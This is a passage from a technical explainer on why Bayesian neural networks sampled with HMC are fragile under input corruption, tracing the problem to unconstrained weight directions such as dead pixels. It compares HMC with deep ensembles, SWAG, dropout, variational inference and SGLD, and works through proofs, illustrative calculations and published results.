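The proofs require a combination of inputs to be exactly constant, but the projection experiment found the same behaviour where it was only nearly constant. Bayesian linear regression gives an idea of how near is near enough, because its posterior has an exact formula. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, prior variance $\alpha^2$ and $n$ training examples whose inputs have variance $\lambda$ along some principal component, the weight along that component satisfies

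$$\frac{\text{posterior variance}}{\text{prior variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n\lambda\alpha^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The table gives this ratio for a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1/100, the value used for the MNIST networks.

| Input variance along the direction | Prior variance kept, 60,000 examples | Prior variance kept, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | almost 100% |
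| 0.01 | 14% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 67% |

An exactly constant direction remains unconstrained no matter how many training examples there are. A nearly constant direction is effectively unconstrained until the training set is large enough, and how large that is depends on the width of the prior. A wider prior makes the posterior contract more relative to the prior, but still leaves a larger posterior variance.

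The thresholds don't carry over to a neural network, where the sensitivity of the loss to a neuron's input replaces $1/\sigma^2$. This sensitivity differs between neurons and images. It is close to zero for images that the network classifies with great confidence, so a network may constrain a nearly constant direction much less than the regression formula suggests. No theorem establishes how small the variance must be, and for convolutional networks the evidence is the projection experiment, which used only MNIST.

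### Later layers

The same argument can apply deeper in the network. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every training image, the neuron is dead, and the next layer receives a constant zero from it, just as the first layer does from a dead pixel. The neuron's outgoing weights then have no effect on the likelihood.

Whether a neuron is dead depends on the weights of the earlier layers, which differ from one posterior sample to the next. Izmailov and colleagues therefore state that the posterior of a neuron's outgoing weights equals their prior, given earlier-layer weights that make the neuron dead. They expect dead neurons to be common in very deep networks with many more weights than necessary, but they don't report a count.

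In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) measured a more general kind of redundancy. In networks with one hidden layer, they grouped neurons with similar outputs on the training data and checked whether some combination of the outputs in a group was constant over all training examples. This is the condition of Proposition 2, applied one layer up. Such combinations became more common as the networks grew, and they appeared in nearly every posterior sample from the larger networks.

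They also give an approximate argument that covers all layers at once. Around a trained solution, they replace the posterior with a Gaussian whose inverse covariance is

$$J^\top\Upsilon J + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}I.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivative of every training output with respect to every weight, and $\Upsilon$ measures how sharply the loss responds to the outputs. In any direction that $J$ maps to zero, only the prior's term remains, so the variance is $\alpha^2$. This condition covers far more directions than the exact results do, but some of them are flat only for very small steps, and a posterior sample may lie far from the trained solution.

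In their samples from deeper networks, the middle-layer weights had distributions close to the prior, but the first- and last-layer weights often did not. This is consistent with the MNIST result because, under Proposition 2, first-layer weights are unconstrained only where the inputs are redundant. Image pixels are much more redundant than the short lists of measurements in most of their datasets.

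A posterior that looks like the prior one weight at a time can still contain a lot of information from the data. Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that has one input and $M$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x.$$

A linear network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of $M$ units has $2M$ weights, but its predictions depend only on the slope $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. Even if the data determine $\beta$ exactly, the variance of each weight approaches its prior value as $M$ grows. The information about the slope is in the covariance between each pair $w_{1,m}$ and $w_{2,m}$, which equals $\beta/M$. For a slope of 1 and 100 hidden units, each covariance is only 0.01, but the products $w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$ still sum to exactly 1. The sampled weights of larger networks also had an intricate pattern of correlations, and there was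 no sign that the posterior ignored the data.

Some researchers deliberately put a BNN's uncertainty in these directions. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) proposes restricting an approximate posterior to the null space, the set of weight changes that leave a linearized network's training predictions unchanged. This avoids a problem with many approximate posteriors, which also vary the weights in directions that the data constrain, so their averaged predictions fit the training data worse. Bayes' rule also requires the posterior to keep the prior's spread in unconstrained directions, so HMC makes no inference error by keeping it. Whether the spread is desirable depends on whether the prior is a sensible guess about what those weights should do on new inputs.

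### Very small training sets

A small set of training images is constant along many directions because the sample is small. A first-layer neuron in the fully connected MNIST network has 785 weights, including its bias. Fifty training images can constrain at most 50 combinations of these weights, which leaves at least 735 free. This suggests that a BNN might do badly even on ordinary test images, which vary along many of those directions.

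Izmailov and colleagues trained the network on small subsets of MNIST and tested it on uncorrupted digits. The values in the second column follow from the counting argument, except in the last row, where the value is the number of dead pixels only.

| Training images | Unconstrained directions per neuron, at least | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 735 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 685 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
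| 1,000 | 65 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

HMC is 13 points behind with 50 images, 9 points behind with 100, and level with 1,000. Unconstrained directions remain at 1,000 images, but Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the low-variance directions in a sample of that size are mostly the same as in the rest of MNIST, so ordinary test digits hardly vary along them either. The 65 dead pixels are an exact example, because they are also black in every uncorrupted test image and their random weights don't reduce accuracy there.

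The results fit the theory but don't isolate the first layer as the cause. Fifty images also leave the later layers loosely constrained, which could lower HMC's accuracy in the same way. The published figures also don't include a measure of variation between runs. One could separate the two explanations by removing the part of each test image outside the span of the training images. If the first layer's free directions are the cause, HMC should then recover most of the 13 points.

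## How the spread in weights becomes wrong predictions

The random weights on dead pixels have no effect while those pixels stay black. Once a corruption brightens them, the weights affect every neuron in the first hidden layer. The MAP solution has weights near zero on those pixels, so brightening them barely changes its hidden neurons.

### An illustration with 64 dead pixels

The calculation below is an illustration, not an experimental result. It assumes 64 dead pixels whose weights have a prior standard deviation of $\alpha = 0.1$. MNIST has 65 dead pixels, but 64 has a whole-number square root. The posterior over these weights equals the prior, so they have the same spread across sampled networks. The calculation then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 3$ to a test image. Izmailov and colleagues used these values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ in their MNIST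 experiments.

The input to a hidden unit changes by

$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \varepsilon_i w_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise on pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is that pixel's weight. Each product has mean zero and standard deviation $0.1\cdot 3 = 0.3$. Variances of independent terms add up, so $\delta$ has standard deviation

$$s = 0.1\cdot 3\cdot\sqrt{64} = 2.4.$$

If a ReLU unit's input on the clean image is $\mu$, its expected output over the sampled networks is

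$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\mu+\delta)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\varphi$ is its density.

| Clean input | Clean output | Expected output with noise | Standard deviation of output | Chance that the noise switches the unit on or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 34% |
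| 5 | 5 | 5.02 | 2.36 | 2% |

The disturbance has mean zero, but it raises the expected output because the ReLU cuts off large negative disturbances and passes large positive ones. The increase is largest for units near their threshold and almost zero for a clean input of 5.

The spread is at least as harmful as the rise. On the clean image, the outputs of the first two units differ by 1, which the later layers can use to tell digits apart. With noise, the standard deviations of these outputs across sampled networks are 1.06 and 1.73. Both are larger than that difference, so in some networks the first unit has the higher output.

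With $k$ free directions instead of 64 pixels, the standard deviation becomes $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{k}$. These directions can combine several pixels, because independent noise of equal strength on every pixel is equally strong in every direction. The real disturbance is probably larger than 2.4, because MNIST also has many nearly constant directions in which the weights keep most of their prior spread.

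### Noise compared with a constant offset

Fog and added brightness raise many pixel values together. If all 64 dead pixels rise by 3, a hidden unit's input shifts by $3\sum_i w_i$, which again has a standard deviation of 2.4 across sampled networks.

Within one sampled network, however, $\sum_i w_i$ is a fixed number for each unit. One unit may always receive +3.1 and another −1.8, whether the image is a 2 or a 7. The later layers therefore receive the same added pattern with every image, and if the pattern is strong enough, the network tends to assign every image to the same class. With noise, the pattern differs from image to image, so the network's errors are more spread out over the classes.

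In the exact BMA, an offset and a noise pattern of equal length along free directions have the same effect on the averaged prediction. Let $v$ be any fixed change to the pixels along these directions. It shifts the input of each first-layer unit by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$, independently of the other units, so the distribution of the shifts depends only on the length of $v$. The exact average is therefore the same as if one added fresh Gaussian noise with this standard deviation to the input of every first-layer unit and averaged the outputs. This argument requires exactly free directions and an independent Gaussian prior with equal variance for every weight.

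### When the disturbance overwhelms the image

In Proposition 1, Izmailov and colleagues studied the extreme case by comparing the MAP solution with the BMA when a dead pixel takes a new value $c$. If the prior on that pixel's weights is independent of the rest and peaks at zero, the MAP solution sets those weights to zero, so its prediction doesn't depend on $c$.

For a sampled network, the proof uses the fact that ReLU satisfies $\phi(ca) = c\,\phi(a)$ for any positive $c$. Let $W_i$ be the weights from the dead pixel to the first hidden layer, and let $x_{\text{rest}}$ and $W_{\text{rest}}$ be the other pixels and their weights, with the biases included.

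1. The first layer's output is $\phi(x_{\text{rest}}W_{\text{rest}} + cW_i)$. Taking out the factor $c$ gives
$$c\,\phi\!\left(W_i + \frac{x_{\text{rest}}W_{\text{rest}}}{c}\right).$$
The contribution from the rest of the image is now divided by $c$.
2. The same step works in every later layer, where the biases shrink relative to the signal in the same way.
3. The class scores that enter the softmax are therefore
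$$c\,z_W + \Delta, \qquad z_W = \phi(\dots\phi(\phi(W_i)W^2)\dots)W^l,$$
where $W^2,\dots,W^l$ are the weights of the later layers. The remainder $\Delta$ has a length of at most some constant $K$, however large $c$ becomes.
4. The vector $z_W$ depends on the sampled weights but not on the image. If its largest entry leads the others by at least $\varepsilon$, the same class has the highest score whenever $c > \sqrt2\,K/\varepsilon$. Beyond that point, the network gives this class to every image.

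The published threshold omits the factor $\sqrt2$ that accounts for errors in two scores at once. The omission doesn't affect the conclusion when $c$ is large enough.

The proof makes three assumptions about the network:

- The activation function has the scaling property and a bounded slope. ReLU has both. The Swish function in the ResNet-20 lacks the exact scaling property but behaves much like ReLU for large inputs.
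- All the weights other than those from the dead pixel stay within a fixed bound. A Gaussian prior violates this assumption, since it gives some probability to arbitrarily large weights.
- The vector $z_W$ has a clear largest entry, so there is no near-tie between classes.

The formal result therefore doesn't cover the Gaussian BNN in the experiments, but this gap looks minor. Every sampled network has finite weights, so the argument works for each one with its own value of $K$. With an unbounded prior, no single threshold works for all possible samples, but there is still one that works for 99% of them, provided that ties in $z_W$ have probability zero.

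The result applies to sufficiently large disturbances, but does not establish that fog or noise of realistic strength is large enough. If a network predicted the same class for every image, its accuracy on ten equally common digits would be 10%. The fully connected BNN scored 22.3% on brightened digits and 43.2% with Gaussian noise, so its predictions still depended partly on the image.

For a very large $c$, each network also becomes nearly certain of its chosen class, because the gaps between its scores grow with $c$. The average then gives each class a probability equal to the share of sampled networks that chose it, and these shares are the same for every image. If the networks are evenly split, the average is very uncertain, which is appropriate, but it no longer contains information about the digit.

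### Why averaging does not cancel the error

The random weights have mean zero, so one might expect their effects to cancel over many networks. They do cancel in a model that is linear in its weights. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is Gaussian, and its mean is also its peak. The average prediction is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[w^\top x] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top x = w_{\text{MAP}}^\top x.$$

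If the 64 disturbed pixels were inputs to such a model, its mean prediction would still match MAP's, but their weights would add a standard deviation of 2.4 to its uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues note that Gaussian process regression is protected in the same way.

A linear classifier would also do fairly well. With a separate set of weights for each class, the disturbance adds independent noise of equal variance to all ten class scores, so if the other weights are held fixed, the class with the highest clean score still has the highest average probability. That probability falls towards 0.1 as the noise grows, but with enough samples the predicted class stays the same. One would want a Bayesian method to respond to an unfamiliar input in this way.

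A hidden layer removes this symmetry between the classes. The ReLU turns a zero-mean disturbance into an average rise, such as the 0.54 in the illustration, which the outgoing weights carry through later layers to the class scores. After training, these weights differ between classes, so some classes gain more than others. This shift is part of the expected value, so drawing more networks cannot remove it.

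In the illustration, the expected outputs for clean inputs of −1 and 1 still differ by 1, so averaging the hidden outputs over many networks would preserve that difference. But a BMA averages only the final probabilities, after each network's disturbed values have passed through the remaining layers, and by then many of the networks predict a wrong class.

Izmailov and colleagues measured how the accuracy of the fully connected network on MNIST changes with the number of HMC samples.

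| Test set | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Change of scale | 67.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Canny edges | 58.8% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Stripe | 28.2% | 34.8% | 38.0% |

Increasing the number of samples 120-fold makes no real difference for brightness. Averaging helps with some other corruptions, and most of the gain comes from the first 100 samples. Stripe improves the most, by almost ten points, and is still changing after 100 samples. Too few samples can therefore explain part of the error on some corruptions, but not the failure on brightened digits.

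Averaging also seems to help with Gaussian noise. At a noise level of 3, a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate in the first paper by Izmailov and colleagues, while the average of 90 samples was 43.2% accurate in the follow-up. The experiments may have used different priors, so this comparison only roughly measures the benefit. The average is still far less accurate than the MAP solution.

### Does noise hurt only in the free directions?

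In the first paper, Izmailov and colleagues explained the sensitivity to noise differently. In their account, HMC samples fit the training data less closely than networks from ordinary training, so each sample is worse on its own, and on noisy images averaging can no longer make up for this.

An experiment in the follow-up paper helps separate this explanation from the one about free directions. Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST test digits along either the 50 highest-variance or the 50 lowest-variance principal components of the training images. The BMA and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components, but along the low-variance components the MAP solution was very robust and the BMA was not.

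If a looser fit made the sampled networks fragile in general, the BMA should also do worse than MAP under noise along the high-variance components. It doesn't, which favours the explanation based on free directions, at least for this fully connected network. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of different corruptions, because only the direction of the noise changes.

The experiment tests only components with zero variance, which is the case that the theory covers exactly. MNIST has at least 65 of these, one for each dead pixel, so the 50 lowest-variance components are all of this kind. A noise level of 3 along these 50 directions would disturb each hidden unit by about $0.1\cdot3\cdot\sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$. The experiment doesn't show how much damage comes from directions that are only nearly constant, which matter more for convolutional networks and natural photographs.

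The follow-up also suggests that posterior samples may lie in sharper parts of the loss surface, where a small change in the data raises the loss more. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss of a ResNet-56 around a trained solution and found that corrupting the data increased the loss less at that solution than at randomly chosen points nearby, which were not HMC samples.

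### Which corruptions break the dependence

A corruption should do the most damage when it adds variation along directions that were constant or nearly constant in training. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues projected corrupted MNIST images onto the principal components of the training images. They did the same with 5×5 patches for the convolutional network.

Gaussian noise increased the variance by a similar amount along every component, including those with almost no variance in training, so it breaks linear dependences between pixels in both whole images and patches. Translation left the distribution of the patch projections unchanged, because moving a digit sideways produces much the same patches in different places. This matches the results for the convolutional BNN, which was competitive on translated digits but far behind under Gaussian noise.

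Translation is less harmless for a fully connected network, because it can move part of a digit onto dead pixels. The disturbance should still be smaller than under noise, which affects all the dead pixels. If a shifted stroke covers only four of the 64 dead pixels, the disturbance is a quarter as long as if all 64 had changed by the same amount. The length of the disturbance may also explain why impulse noise, which changes only scattered pixels, does much less damage than strong Gaussian noise.

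The explanation fits brightness and fog less well. Izmailov and colleagues report that on MNIST these corruptions raise the average input by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. In the 64-pixel illustration, an offset of 1.44 disturbs a hidden unit by about 1.2, half as much as noise with a standard deviation of 3. Yet the fully connected BNN does worse with brightness than with noise. The MAP solution also does worse with brightness, falling to 50.6%, so part of the decline must come through directions that the training data constrain.

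The convolutional network shows a separate problem. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output, away from the edges of the image, by

$$c\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b},$$

which is the offset times the sum of the filter's weights. If this is a large negative number, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere, and the filter transmits nothing about the image. If it is a large positive number, the pattern in the image survives on top of a constant that the later layers did not encounter in training.

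This problem can occur without a broken linear dependence. Training patches range from fully black to mostly white, so their average brightness varies widely and the data constrain the sum of a filter's weights. The corruption causes the problem by moving the input too far along a direction in which the training data already vary. A prior that keeps the sums near zero improves accuracy on both corruptions, which supports this explanation.

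The BNN with the Laplace prior may have fallen to the level of guessing because its prior was so wide. On MNIST, that prior had a variance of 1/3 per weight, compared with 1/100 for the Gaussian. If the sum of a filter's 25 weights kept its full prior spread, brightness would shift the filter's output by about 4.2 under the Laplace prior and 0.7 under the Gaussian. The posterior spread should be smaller, so these figures are only a rough guide to the difference.

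Two other results are hard to explain with broken dependences:

- **House numbers.** Photographs from SVHN have bright pixels near the edges, where MNIST digits are always black. The fully connected BNN should therefore do worse than the MAP solution, but the two had similar accuracy. One possible reason is that no method trained on handwritten digits had much accuracy to lose on these photographs.
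- **Blur.** The ResNet-20 BNN was especially vulnerable to blur, which removes fine detail instead of adding it. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, show that Gaussian blur only rescales the directions along which images already vary, if one ignores edges and assumes that image statistics are the same at every position. A direction with no variance still has none after blurring.

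Wang and Aitchison accept the free-directions explanation and base a correction on it. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms a batch of corrupted test images so that its means and spatial correlations match those of the training data, and repeats this at every layer. Because it leaves the sampled weights unchanged, they could apply it to the published HMC samples for CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy gains at the highest corruption intensity from ShiftMatch and from a simpler version that matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

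| Correction | HMC | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of each channel | +21.9 points | +10.6 points |
| ShiftMatch | +24.6 points | +12.4 points |

After ShiftMatch, HMC and the ensemble had very similar accuracy. HMC's disadvantage on corrupted images therefore comes largely from changes in the statistics of the inputs and hidden features, as the explanation predicts. The sampled networks can still recognize the objects once ShiftMatch reverses those changes. However, the comparison with uncorrected methods is unfair because ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with the same corruption.

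The simpler correction provides most of the gain, even though it doesn't restore correlations between neighbouring pixels. This suggests that shifts in mean and scale are a large part of the problem in the ResNet-20, and that broken dependences in the first layer may be a smaller part. But the two are difficult to separate, because a broken dependence in the first layer adds variance to the hidden features, and rescaling those features in later layers would reduce its effect. Applying each correction to the input layer alone would show how much of the gain comes from that layer.

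## Why deep ensembles and cheaper approximations are less affected

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of approximate MAP solutions, which put almost no weight on combinations of inputs that stayed constant in training. A corruption along such a combination therefore barely affects any member. Some approximate Bayesian methods are robust for the same reason, because they stay close to a MAP solution, but this doesn't seem to explain why SGLD is robust.

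### What weight decay does to a free weight

Let $v$ be the weight along an unconstrained direction. The loss on each training example is the same whatever the value of $v$, so the gradient of $v$ comes from the penalty alone. A step of gradient descent with weight decay reduces to

$$v \leftarrow \left(1-\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\right)v, \qquad\text{so after } t \text{ steps}\qquad v_t \approx v_0\,e^{-t\eta/\alpha^2}.$$

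The choice of batches doesn't matter, because no example affects $v$. The ensemble members start from different random values $v_0$, but $v$ moves towards zero in all of them.

How close they get depends on the length of training. Izmailov and colleagues trained each ResNet-20 in their ensemble for 500 epochs with batches of 80 images, or 256,000 steps. The weight decay was 10, and the step size started at $3\cdot10^{-7}$ and followed a cosine schedule, so it averaged about half that value. The momentum of 0.9 makes the steps effectively ten times as long. If the step size applies to the loss summed over the training set, as its tiny value suggests, the exponent is

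$$256{,}000\cdot 1.5\cdot10^{-7}\cdot10\cdot10 \approx 3.8.$$

A free weight then shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. If it started at 0.447, one standard deviation of the prior in the HMC runs, it would end at about 0.01.

The exact MAP solution sets the free combination of weights to zero for every neuron in the first layer (Proposition 2, second part). If a corruption moves an image a distance $d$ out of the hyperplane that contains the training images, the input to each of these neurons changes by $d$ times this combination. The change is always zero for the MAP solution, but for a posterior sample it is $d$ times a random draw from the prior.

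Averaging the ensemble's members preserves this protection because the disturbance doesn't affect any member's predictions. The members also make similar predictions for such an image, whether or not the disturbance carries useful information.

This helps explain why the expectations of 2020 were wrong. The networks in ensembles and MultiSWAG have free weights near zero in every basin, so their good results under shift could not show what happens when those weights also vary.

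### Nearly constant directions

Natural photographs mostly have nearly constant directions rather than exactly constant ones. Bayesian linear regression again gives an idea of what to expect. If the posterior keeps a share $r$ of the prior variance along a direction, the MAP weight is $1-r$ times the unpenalized least-squares estimate. The less the data constrain a direction, the more the penalty shrinks the MAP weight and the wider the posterior remains.

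With 60,000 examples, a noise variance of 1, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and an input variance of 0.0001 along the direction, $r$ is 94%. If the true weight is zero, label noise gives the MAP weight a typical size of 0.023, while the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.097. If the input variance is 0.01 instead, these figures are 0.035 and 0.038, so the MAP solution loses much of its advantage. The MAP solution is robust along nearly constant directions only where the training data provide little information compared with the prior.

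### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, $v$ would stay at its random starting value. Izmailov and colleagues trained both the fully connected and the convolutional network on MNIST with regularization strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, keeping all other settings fixed. Regularization improved accuracy on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise. But the networks without it were still competitive, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to the small starting weights that most initialization schemes use.

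They then trained the fully connected network without regularization, drawing its starting weights from a uniform distribution between $-b$ and $b$, with $b$ equal to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions.

A uniform distribution between $-b$ and $b$ has standard deviation $b/\sqrt3$. With the 64 dead pixels and noise level of 3 from the earlier illustration, the disturbance to a hidden unit therefore has standard deviation $3\cdot8\cdot b/\sqrt3\approx13.9\,b$. The table also includes He initialization, a common scheme that sets the weight variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs.

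| Source of the free weights | Standard deviation of a weight | Disturbance to a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform start, $b=0.01$ | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| He initialization, 784 inputs | 0.051 | 1.2 |
| Uniform start, $b=0.1$ | 0.058 | 1.4 |
| HMC sample, prior variance 1/100 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Uniform start, $b=1$ | 0.58 | 13.9 |

By this estimate, a network with He initialization and no weight decay would be disturbed half as much as an HMC sample, and one that starts from $b=1$ would be disturbed almost six times as much. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the dead pixels, though, because large starting weights also change what the rest of the network learns.

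An ensemble trained without weight decay therefore behaves, along free directions, like a BNN whose prior is the distribution of starting weights. Each member has its own random free weights, and these do little harm only if that distribution is narrow. The main text of the follow-up attributes SGD's robustness mainly to explicit regularization. That claim is too strong given these results, because small starting weights can provide much of the same protection.

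The choice of optimizer matters less. Adam and Adadelta, which adapt the step size for each weight, performed about as well as SGD with the convolutional network and somewhat worse on some corruptions with the fully connected one. L-BFGS, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, did comparatively poorly. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that it lacked regularization, but the problem is probably something else, since adding a simple penalty didn't help and SGD did well without one.

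### SWAG and dropout

Izmailov and colleagues expect SWAG's Gaussian to have very little variance along free directions, even though the true posterior is widest there. SWAG fits the Gaussian late in training, when weight decay has already brought the weights along those directions close to zero. Batch noise doesn't add variance there either, because the gradient of the training loss along a free direction is zero for every batch.

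The diagonal term in SWAG's covariance slightly weakens this protection. The covariance is the average of this diagonal matrix, which treats each weight separately, and a low-rank matrix, which records how the weights moved together. Suppose two pixels are always equal and SGD changes only the sum of their weights. The low-rank matrix gives the difference between the weights no variance, but the diagonal matrix adds some, so the difference has a third of the sum's variance. This is still small if the weights hardly moved late in training.

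Dropout at prediction time also starts from an approximate MAP solution. If the first layer has zero weight on a free combination of inputs, turning off hidden units doesn't change that, so the disturbance doesn't affect any of the thinned networks.

Applying dropout to the input pixels during training would also protect the network. If two pixels are always equal in the training data, dropout would sometimes remove one and keep the other, breaking the linear dependence between them. The data would then constrain the weights on both pixels. Dropout would not help with a pixel that is always zero.

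### Two kinds of variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple distribution $q(w)$ by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D}|w)\right]-\text{KL}\left(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\right).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the training data, and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Whether the method shares the BNN's problem depends on which distributions $q$ can represent.

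A Gaussian $q$ with an unrestricted covariance matrix does have the same problem. The first term is constant along a free direction, so the best $q$ matches the prior exactly in that direction. This kind of variational inference is hardly practical for neural networks. Even the fully connected MNIST network has about 269,000 weights, so its covariance matrix would have 36 billion distinct entries.

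Mean-field inference restricts $q$ to a separate Gaussian for each weight, without correlations. Take two pixels that are always equal, and suppose that the data reduce the variance of the sum of their weights to 1% of its prior value. The true posterior keeps 100% of the prior variance for the difference. By symmetry, a mean-field Gaussian has the same variance $s^2$ for both weights, and therefore also along the directions of their sum and their difference. For a Gaussian posterior, the best fit averages the inverse variances of these two directions:

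$$\frac{1}{s^2}=\frac12\left(\frac{100}{\alpha^2}+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad s^2\approx0.02\,\alpha^2.$$

The difference therefore keeps only 2% of its prior variance. A wider Gaussian would also increase the variance of the sum, so the network would fit the training data worse. The narrow Gaussian is a poor approximation of the posterior, but it makes the network much less sensitive when a corruption gives the two pixels different values.

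Dead pixels, which are zero in every training image, are an exception. The data don't constrain a dead pixel's weight, and its posterior is independent of the other weights. A mean-field Gaussian can represent this exactly, so it gives the weight its full prior variance.

On MNIST, mean-field inference did better than this exception might suggest. With Gaussian noise, it was 19 points more accurate than HMC and only eight points less accurate than MAP. Normalizing the images may be one reason, because it can tie a dead pixel's free direction to the neuron's bias. Mean-field inference can't represent that link, so it narrows the distributions of both.

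Mean-field inference beat the MAP solution by 18 points on brightness. Ignoring free directions can't explain this, because the MAP solution ignores them too. Mean-field training may have helped, because drawing random weights at every step adds random offsets to the hidden units. Added brightness also shifts these units by constant amounts, so the network may have learned to tolerate such shifts. This is a guess, and the published table gives no measure of variation between runs.

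For the ResNet-20, Izmailov and colleagues initialized the mean of the mean-field distribution from a network trained with SGD. The result may therefore have stayed fairly close to a MAP solution, which would also make it more robust.

### Why SGLD is harder to explain

SGLD should approach the same posterior as HMC, yet it was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the 2021 comparison. In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues discuss ensembles, SWAG, dropout and variational inference, but they don't analyse SGLD.

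A natural guess is that SGLD was too slow to spread out along free directions. The published settings don't support it. With step size $\epsilon$, SGLD updates a free weight by

$$v\leftarrow\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha^2}\right)v+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. This is weight decay plus random noise, and the two balance when the variance of $v$ equals the prior variance $\alpha^2$. The chain largely forgets its starting value after about $\alpha^2/\epsilon$ steps. For the ResNet-20, $\alpha^2$ was 1/5 and $\epsilon$ was $10^{-6}$, which gives 200,000 steps, or about 390 epochs.

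Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 epochs of each chain and sampled for another 9,000. Even if a free weight started at zero, its variance should have reached about 99% of the prior variance before sampling began. Some versions of SGLD define the step size so that this takes twice as long, but the variance would still have reached 92% by then. Batch noise does not reduce the spread either, because the training loss has no gradient along these directions.

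SGLD should thus have much the same spread as HMC in exactly free directions. In nearly constant directions, its spread should be at least as wide as the posterior's, because batch noise can only widen it. If this spread were the main cause of HMC's failure with the ResNet-20, SGLD should fail too, but it doesn't.

This suggests that first-layer free directions explain less of the problem in the ResNet-20 than in the fully connected MNIST network. Wang and Aitchison's ShiftMatch results support the same conclusion.

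SGLD may instead differ from HMC in the directions that the data constrain. Batch noise tends to be stronger where gradients vary more between examples, and it may push the chain out of sharp parts of the loss surface, where corruption may do more harm. Neither idea has much direct evidence.

Another possibility is that SGLD stayed closer to the kind of network that ordinary training finds. Each chain ran for 10,000 epochs, compared with about 20 million for an HMC chain. That is long enough to spread out along free directions but may be too short to reach distant parts of the posterior. Still, SGLD doesn't simply behave like a trained network, since its averaged predictions on ordinary test images were slightly less confident than HMC's, while the deep ensemble's were more confident.

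One could test the role of free directions by projecting SGLD's first-layer filters onto the principal components of the training patches, as the follow-up did for HMC on MNIST. If the filters vary as much as the prior does along the low-variance components, something elsewhere in the network must cause HMC's failure. Otherwise, the calculation above leaves out something about how SGLD behaves.

### Adding posterior spread to ensemble members

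*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested whether replacing each member of a deep ensemble with a local distribution over weights would improve the ensemble's averaged prediction. The experiments used 30 trained networks for each pairing of dataset and architecture, combined into ensembles of up to 20. There were two image datasets, one dataset of film review sentiment and one of molecular energies.

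The study added spread to the trained networks using SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and a version of that approximation refined with normalizing flows. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the final layer's weights using the curvature of the loss, and leaves all other weights at their trained values. Normalizing flows can bend this Gaussian into more complicated shapes. The study also included SWA, which averages weights from late in a training run into one network. SWAG uses this average as the centre of its Gaussian.

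The table gives each method's average rank for log-likelihood on ordinary test data, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Method | One member | Five members | Twenty members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flows | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Added spread helps a single network, which otherwise has nothing to average. The benefit disappears as the ensemble grows, and among ensembles of 20, those made of ordinary networks ranked first. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, however, and all the methods had similar accuracy with two or more members. On the molecular data, some ensembles with added spread kept a slight lead.

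SWA and SWAG share the same centre, but SWAG adds variation around it, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of that spread. In several cases, an ensemble of SWA networks did better than one with SWAG's spread, so the spread seems to have hurt performance.

Added spread gave only a slight advantage on out-of-distribution measures. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the out-of-distribution images came from SVHN and CIFAR-100, which have different classes. These tests therefore show how a network responds to unfamiliar objects, not how accurately it classifies corrupted photographs of familiar ones.

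The added spread is also quite different from that of the HMC posterior. SWAG has little variance along free directions, and the last-layer methods leave the first layer unchanged. A Laplace approximation over all the weights, however, would have the prior's variance along a free direction, because the only curvature there comes from the prior. The results for the last-layer version are therefore weak evidence of how full posterior spread would affect an ensemble.

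### Starting samplers from ensemble members

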